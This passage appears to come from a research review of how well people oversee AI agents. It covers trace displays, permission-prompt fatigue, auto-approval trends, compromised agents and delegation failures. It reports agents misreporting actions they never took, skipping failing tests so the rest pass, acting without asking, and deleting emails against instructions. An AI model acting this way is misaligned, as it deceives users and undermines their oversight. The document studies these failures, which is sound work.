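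On the Japan trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. Participants who could correct its actions did better, but more than three quarters of them still ended up with the wrong result. On the alarm task, the agent's plan was already right, and some participants made it worse by editing it. Involvement also increased participants' workload and lowered their confidence.

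The currency task is a harsh test of attention. Its plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. A tutorial explained this rule, which users wouldn't have known from everyday life. GPT-3.5 is also very old. The more durable finding is that people trusted well-organised plans that covered most of the request, and newer agents write more convincing plans than GPT-3.5 did.

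### Reading the record of what an agent did

Many agents show a trace, a record of their steps, reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people find errors in the traces of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. It reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of the three reached the right answer.

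The second study compared three summaries of the trace. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty. But participants' explanations also suggest that the type of summary mattered. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can take reasonable steps to reach a web page and still misread the price on it.

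In the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list, linked each item to the evidence in the trace, and compared the new display with the original one. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with 0.2 usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Original trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
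|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The reported averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 errors with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy with the new display came entirely from two correct answers that people wrongly rejected when using the original trace. The new display also made people faster and more confident. With 12 participants, the intervals are too wide to determine the size of any of these effects.

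The ticks on the checklist may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the list by hand from the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Agents often report work they haven't done, and presenting their reports more clearly can make the false ones more convincing.

### Checks that could not have found the error

People can also check a lot without checking where the mistake is. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the supplied tests on two others, and contained a defect that the tests didn't detect on the remaining two. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

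Participants easily recognised the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made an effort. One task was to total a member's charges, refunds and cancellations, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got.

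| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Made at least one check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest drop is between making any check and making a relevant one. Telling these users what the supplied tests had left out would probably have helped more than telling them to check more.

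Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect on the share they fixed. Feedback may have helped. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects.

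Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure is tentative because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that one success can be enough to make users complacent again.

The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Some participants also considered the tasks low-stakes and said they would check important work more carefully. But people the researchers interviewed beforehand said they checked less when busy, as people often are at work. Careful checking also takes time. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although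 some of the extra time went to the repair.

### Working with a compromised agent

In the experiments above, the agents' mistakes were accidental. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined what people notice when someone has tampered with an agent so that it works against its user. They gave 303 people three tasks each from a set of nine, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or booking a trip. The agent might recommend the wrong candidate, skew the diagnosis or misstate a price. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants in neutral terms whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

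| Warning | Noticed something | Identified the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | |
| An alert that interrupted suspicious replies | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The 8.6% figure applies only to people who saw a single notice at the start. It includes those who answered "unsure", which raises it, but it may leave out people who noticed something and had forgotten it by the end. Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants said that they often checked AI output, and a similar share felt confident that they could spot problems. Even in the medical task, where they rated the consequences of errors highest (4.33 out of 5), only 7.3% noticed anything wrong.

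Participants with technical expertise were slightly less likely than others to notice something (6.8% compared with 9.6% in the group that saw one notice), though the overall difference is small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts concentrated on the quality of the work and took the agent's process for granted. In the programming experiment, where the error was in the code itself, expertise clearly helped. Expertise may help people find the kinds of error they know how to look for but give little protection against others.

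Participants who saw reminders or alerts but noticed nothing wrong often trusted the agent more afterward. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They apparently took the warnings as a sign that a safety system was monitoring the agent, which could lead them to watch it less closely themselves.

The interrupting alerts worked best where checking was easy. They raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6% to 40% for cover letters and from 10% to 50% for web searches, but only from 8% to 15% for travel bookings, where people had to compare several details. Even these results assume that another system has already identified the reply as suspicious. Every task involved a compromised agent, so the experiment doesn't show how often the alerts would make people doubt an agent that was working properly.

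### Approving commands one at a time

Coding agents often rely on permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of whether people read these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with its coding agent, Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

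Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so after 50 prompts the testers were only slightly more likely to reject a dangerous command than users are to reject an average one. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers who went through 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest in how quickly they worked or approved prompts.

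The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a deleted file would have had no consequences for them. People may be more careful with their own projects. But low stakes alone can't explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic also cites is much weaker evidence that users click without reading. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so repeated approval doesn't show that they trust the agent.

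Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this lack of information as normal, since most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line.

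*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes reviewing the code an agent writes from approving the actions it takes while writing it. Some of Anthropic's testers may have been concentrating on the code and treating the approval prompts as an interruption.

Anthropic responded by making automated checks the default. The checks blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and adding the testers' decisions would have stopped only six more. New sessions of Claude Code on most individual and team plans began using these checks on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The company had an interest in showing that the change was safe, because its customers get more done when the agent doesn't stop to ask. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this advice is sound only if they review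 more attentively than its testers did.

### What missed errors do to the value of checking

The delegation example shows how much this matters. With an 85% agent and a two-minute check, replacing the assumed catch rate of 80% with the testers' 13.6% changes the average value of a task from a gain of 4.4 minutes to

10 − 2 − 0.15 × 0.864 × 120 ≈ −7.6 minutes.

Delegating without checking loses the user 8 minutes, and checking recovers less than half a minute of that. Even a check that took no time would leave the user 5.6 minutes worse off than working by hand.

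At this catch rate, checking is never the best option, however reliable the agent is. Checking is most likely to help when unchecked delegation breaks even, with errors wasting an average of 10 minutes per task and delegation saving 10. A check that catches a share d of those errors recovers 10d minutes and takes 2, so it saves time only if d is above 20%. A more reliable agent leaves less for the check to catch, while the errors missed with a less reliable agent waste too much time. A user who catches fewer than 20% of errors would do better to delegate without checking or do the task by hand.

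The other experiments produced a wide range of catch rates. The last column applies each of them to the same 85% agent.

| Experiment | Errors caught | Minutes gained per task |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (one notice, share who noticed anything) | 8.6% | −8.5 |
| Anthropic (dangerous commands) | 13.6% | −7.6 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues (silent defects) | 39% | −2.9 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (wrong answers, either display) | 54% | −0.3 |

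The errors differed too much for these figures to rank agents or displays. Researchers also planted or selected the errors, whereas some mistakes in ordinary use are obvious. If half of an agent's errors are visible failures that the user always catches, and the rest are silent defects that the user catches 39% of the time, the overall catch rate is about 70% and checked delegation gains 2.5 minutes per task. An agent that makes silent failures visible can therefore help its user more than a reminder to be careful would.

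### Fewer questions at better moments

Supporters of human supervision can reasonably argue that people's poor performance on a stream of cryptic, mostly harmless requests doesn't show they would do badly with a few clear questions at important moments. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to read than a command, and users often have an opinion about it.

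The developers' 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they reject the right plans. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would stop only 39% of the bad ones, and He and colleagues' participants accepted most of the flawed plans they saw. But the researchers chose those participants' tasks, while developers know what they want from their own projects. Developers may also reject a workable plan because they have thought of a better one.

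There is more direct evidence that the content of a question matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the individual invoices. Nobody could tell this from the final request alone.

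The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups and presented requests to each group in a different way. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
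| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving users better information more than halved unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the combined effect as well may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. In the delegation example, a user who stopped 75.8% of errors would gain 3.7 minutes per task, close to the original 4.4 minutes.

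Such a high catch rate might not last in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe and people have less reason to be suspicious. The drawbacks would grow as well. If an agent made 1,000 requests and ten were unsafe, then at the experiment's rates, users of the fullest display would stop seven or eight of the ten, but they would also reject about 140 safe requests and spend over nine hours deciding. This is a strong argument for using such displays sparingly.

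Most of the eight people interviewed for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) disliked seeing only the agent's finished result. Checking everything was no better, and one person said they would rather do the task by hand than review each of the agent's steps. The researchers then built a model that places checks where they should minimise the total time for a task, including time spent fixing errors.

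A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 30 one-minute steps, each with a 2% chance of going wrong, and a check takes one minute. If the user checks after every k steps, the checks take 30/k minutes in total. The agent makes 0.6 errors on average, and each wastes about (k + 1)/2 minutes, because it must redo everything from the error to the next check. The expected cost is therefore roughly

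30/k + 0.3(k + 1) minutes.

Checking every step costs about 31 minutes, checking only at the end costs about 10, and checking every ten steps costs about 6.

In an experiment with 48 people, Zhou and colleagues compared checks timed by their model with a single check at the end. The model-timed checks reduced the time needed to complete and repair tasks by 13.5%, and 39 participants preferred them. This supports well-timed checks but not less frequent ones, since participants had more than one check when the model set the timing. Neither result shows whether people miss fewer errors. The calculation above assumes that people find every error at the next check, and it covers only work the agent can redo, which excludes most payments and deletions.

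If an agent asks about only a few of its actions, a person or a program has to choose which ones. If the agent asks about a share a of its harmful actions and the user stops a share d of those, the user prevents a × d of all harmful actions. At the best rate in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 75.8%, the agent would have to ask about at least 73% of harmful actions for the user to prevent the 56% needed in the delegation example. In a separate test, the program behind their display detected 89% of violations, which would be enough.

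But a program that can recognise 89% of violations could also block them without asking anyone. Asking the user is worthwhile mainly when the program can't determine what they want, such as whether they would mind the auditor seeing the full invoices. For an obviously destructive command, asking mostly adds a chance that the user will approve it by mistake.

To test fairly whether asking fewer questions helps users catch harmful actions, researchers would have developers use an agent on their own projects for several weeks. They would separately vary whether the agent asks about every command or only a few consequential ones, and whether each question shows a bare command or explains its effect. Another group would have automated checks and no questions. With the developers' consent, the researchers would insert a harmful action perhaps once in several hundred actions and stop it before it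 ran. If each developer faced one such action, the study would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 25%.

Most importantly, the experiment would count every harmful action, including those the agent never asked about. Otherwise, a user who stopped the one bad action the agent asked about would appear attentive even if ten others went through. If asking less often works, people will stop a larger share of all the planted harmful actions without rejecting many more safe ones. If the group with automated checks does just as well, developers should have agents ask only about choices that depend on what the user wants.

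## How reliance changes with experience

Most experiments on supervising agents are short, but people use agents at work for months. With practice, they might learn which tasks need checking, or they might simply check less. Usage records show that experienced users give agents more freedom, but not whether the agents are reliable enough to justify it.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

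Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

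Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than spotting a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help. The interruption rate also leaves out users who wait for the agent to finish and then object. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, such objections were more common than interruptions.

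Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Switching to auto-approval probably can't explain the whole rise. For the switch alone to raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, the rate would have to be 21% with auto-approval and 1% without it. *SWE-chat* found that users interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. Experienced users may therefore also be watching more closely or attempting harder tasks.

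The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have been unusually willing to trust an agent from their first day.

### Skilled monitoring or habit

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. On this view, experienced users have learned that approving every command is a poor use of attention, so they save it for moments that matter. A less favorable explanation is that users get tired of prompts and turn them off, and that interruptions rise only because longer, harder tasks go wrong more often.

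The published rates fit both views because nobody has measured how many turns needed correcting. For example, if 32% of interruptions are corrections at every level of experience, new users correct the agent in 1.6 of every 100 turns and experienced users in 2.9.

| Users | Turns that needed correcting, per 100 | Turns corrected, per 100 | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 1.6 | 40% |
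| Experienced, if their tasks are no harder | 4 | 2.9 | 72% |
| Experienced, if their tasks are much harder | 12 | 2.9 | 24% |

Experienced users could be almost twice as good as new users at catching errors, or little more than half as good. To find out, researchers would have to count the errors in turns that nobody interrupted.

Permission settings partly support the habit view. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice allows it to do almost anything. A rule that someone writes for one tedious task can remain in force for riskier ones. But users who drop the approval prompts may not lose much protection, because Anthropic's testers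 rejected few dangerous commands.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

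Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation because they expect a reviewer with well-founded trust to approve more but inspect just as closely. That expectation seems wrong, since a more reliable agent needs less checking and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

Other evidence makes the fall in comments hard to interpret. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found that the comments they still wrote were no less specific and no less likely to ask for a change. This counts against a general decline in care, although someone who approves code without reading it leaves no comment to analyse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that comments per line of code had roughly halved since early 2024,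 even for changes with no detectable AI involvement, so heavier workloads could be part of the reason.

### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

Using an agent for a long time is different from knowing the work it does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise at the task at hand, so an experienced engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

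| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, with evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Experts also delegated more per message, with a typical message leading the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Delegating a lot of work at once is therefore not in itself a sign of over-reliance.

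The link between expertise and verified success is partly a result of how the two were measured. Claude rated users as more expert if they asked it to verify the right things, and those requests also produce the test results that count as evidence of success. The gap in partial success is less open to this objection. But both success measures come from transcripts, so they miss any defect that appeared after the session ended.

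The result fits the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which skilled programmers fixed more silent defects but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Experts can still defer to an agent, though. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured a randomly assigned option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake.

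### What users change after a failure

*Babysitting AI Agents* examines what people learn when an agent disappoints them. Its team, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect, and excluded cases in which the agent only lacked the skill. They used a language model to find 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, then sorted them into 23 categories and seven groups.

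| Group | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Departs from a plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports actions it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Takes a consequential step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Sounds more certain than the evidence allows | 6.8% |
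| Exposure of information | Reveals customers' names | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Skips failing tests so that the rest pass | 1.9% |

People post about failures they have noticed and found annoying, so these shares are weak evidence of how often each kind occurs. Memory is also unreliable. When the team asked 73 experienced users to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of this behavior said they had experienced it. Users also expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice.

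People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who only thought it could happen. They were also more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with the failure, or become used to it. The survey also included only frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped using agents because of a bad failure.

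The most common longer-term response was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the changes people described. Users tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it overstepped and to check more by hand after it misreported its work. One user discarded everything the agent had done, redid the fix alone, and from then on inspected the changed code instead of trusting the agent's summary.

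These responses suit the failures that prompted them, but new instructions offer little protection. In 13% of the failures on Reddit, the AI ignored an explicit instruction, and Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails after she had told it to confirm first.

Users can accept the result of an agent's work but still wish it had asked first. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this "delegation regret". When OpenClaw sent an email to a professor, all 20 students named the lack of confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file.

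The students gave the email the lowest success rating of the five tasks, 3.70 out of 5, so some of their discomfort may have been about its quality. Each session lasted only about 45 minutes, too short to show whether regret makes people more careful. Regret might have that effect with emails, which are easy to notice in the sent folder, but users can't regret a wrong figure in a spreadsheet until somebody finds it.

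### Stated trust and actual reliance

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found almost no correlation between trust and checking in a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users (0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17). About 37% agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers, and 67% agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it. Even at the lower end of the interval, trust would account for only about 2% of the variation in checking. So even if people become more trusting with experience, trust questionnaires may not give early warning of over-reliance.

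How much people check may depend on the task instead. In the same survey, 68% said they always verified facts, and 37% said the same of creative ideas. But each measure was a single question, and people may overstate how much they check, as participants in the experiment with compromised agents probably did. Pyae therefore shows only that trust doesn't predict how much people say they check.

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and concluded that when reported trust falls, reliance doesn't always fall as much. Only one of the six, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and in it trust fell modestly and reliance fell less. The review's conclusion is plausible but rests on very little evidence.

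Surveys show the same pattern. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants described a significant loss of trust after encountering false information from a language model, but only two people reported using such models less. Convenience is one explanation. A student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

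A user who loses trust in an AI can still be right to keep using it. With the costs used earlier, a user whose estimate of an agent's success rate falls from 99% to 75% should still delegate but start checking the agent's work. Researchers who record only whether people keep using the agent would miss that change.

### Rare errors and late feedback

Users of a good agent have few failures to learn from. In the delegation example, accepting work unchecked is best only if the agent fails about 2% of the time or less. An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 148 tasks without a failure, so a user needs to see roughly 150 successful tasks in a row to be reasonably sure that the agent fails that rarely.

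That calculation assumes the user notices every failure. If they notice only 39%, as participants did with silent programming defects, they need to see about 380 tasks without noticing a failure. They also need to know how many failures they tend to miss, which is hard to learn from experience. A user who stops checking will probably notice even fewer, so the assistant will seem more reliable even though the user has weaker evidence that it is.

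Many errors are also discovered long after the task. Suppose a user delegates ten tasks a week to an agent that fails at one in ten, and mistakes take eight weeks to surface. The user will have delegated 80 tasks, about eight of them failures, before the first mistake appears. Even quick feedback may not be enough, given how slowly participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues changed their beliefs.

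Some working programmers report becoming less cautious with AI tools over time and others report becoming more careful, so an average across them could hide both changes. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), one developer recalled using AI tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier. Another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain.

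### When relying more is correct

Models also change while people are learning about them. In February 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In April, *SWE-chat* cited a METR figure of 12 hours for Claude Code. If an agent improves that quickly, its users should rely on it more. The table applies the earlier delegation rule to an agent whose success rate rises.

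| Agent's success rate | Value if unchecked, per task | Value if checked, per task | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −38 minutes | −1.6 minutes | Do it by hand |
| 90% | −2 minutes | 5.6 minutes | Delegate and check |
| 99% | 8.8 minutes | 7.8 minutes | Delegate without checking |

A well-calibrated user would therefore delegate more and eventually stop checking, and so would someone who had merely become complacent.

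Some evidence suggests that growing reliance has been at least partly justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged whether those tasks had succeeded, so the measure isn't independent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that aimed to double its output with AI and replaced part of its human review with automated review. Developers proposed 1.8 times as many code changes as before and 1.4 times as many reversals of earlier changes, so reversals per change fell by about a fifth. This rate doesn't account for mistakes that developers didn't find.

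Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause of growing autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45. But people take time to discover what a new model can do, so sudden improvements could still produce a gradual change in use.

An update can also make an agent worse at a particular task. Suppose an agent has succeeded at 198 of 200 tasks, so its user has sensibly stopped checking, and then an update cuts its success rate on those tasks to 90%. If the user adds new results to the old record, the overall failure rate takes about 27 more tasks to reach the level that justifies checking. Over those tasks, the user loses about 7.6 minutes per task compared with checking, or nearly three and a half hours in total. A user who knew about the update could start a new record and check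 every result until that record justified stopping.

The kinds of failure people need to watch for may also change. Over the 18 months of Reddit posts, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of all reported failures, while problems with stopping and with wasted resources made up a growing share. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show whether any of these problems became rarer or more common overall. But someone who learned in early 2025 to watch mainly for ignored instructions may now be watching for the wrong failures.

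In August 2026, Anthropic made automated checks the default for most new Claude Code sessions, so a session without permission prompts no longer shows that the user chose to give up approving actions. Later figures on auto-approval therefore can't be treated as a simple continuation of the February trend.

### Following the same users for a year

To tell skill from habit, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first day with an agent and keep track of those who stop using it. The agent should do ordinary office work as well as programming, because code is unusually easy to test. For each task, researchers would record whether the person delegated it, whether they checked the result and how much they said they trusted the agent. Independent reviewers would judge a random sample of the agent's work, including work the user accepted without comment.

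The researchers would also plant errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes "habituation testing", in which reviewers receive harmless but incorrect proposals. If a reviewer approves one, the system blocks it before it takes effect. The planted errors should be rare, because frequent ones would teach people to be more vigilant than usual. Participants would agree to the planted errors at the start without knowing when they would appear.

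The study would randomly assign users to two groups, one that keeps the same version of the agent all year and one that receives every update. If people in the unchanged group checked less and missed more errors as the year went on, improvements in the agent couldn't be the reason. Half of the updated group would receive a notice of which tasks had become more or less reliable, to test whether people can adjust when they know what has changed. Some users in the unchanged group would learn each month which errors they had missed. If they improved and the rest of that group didn't, poor feedback would be a large part of the problem.

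These invented results for the unchanged group show why the overall amount of checking isn't enough. They are based on the assumptions that three quarters of tasks are ones the agent does well, nine in ten planted errors are in the tasks it often gets wrong, and a check finds two thirds of errors.

| Time and explanation | Checks on tasks it does well | Checks on tasks it often gets wrong | All tasks checked | Planted errors caught |
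|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Twelfth month, if users gain skill | 20% | 80% | 35% | 49% |
| Twelfth month, if checking only fades | 35% | 35% | 35% | 23% |

If each person faced one planted error at the start and one at the end, the study would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 30%. It would have to recruit more because some people would leave during the year.
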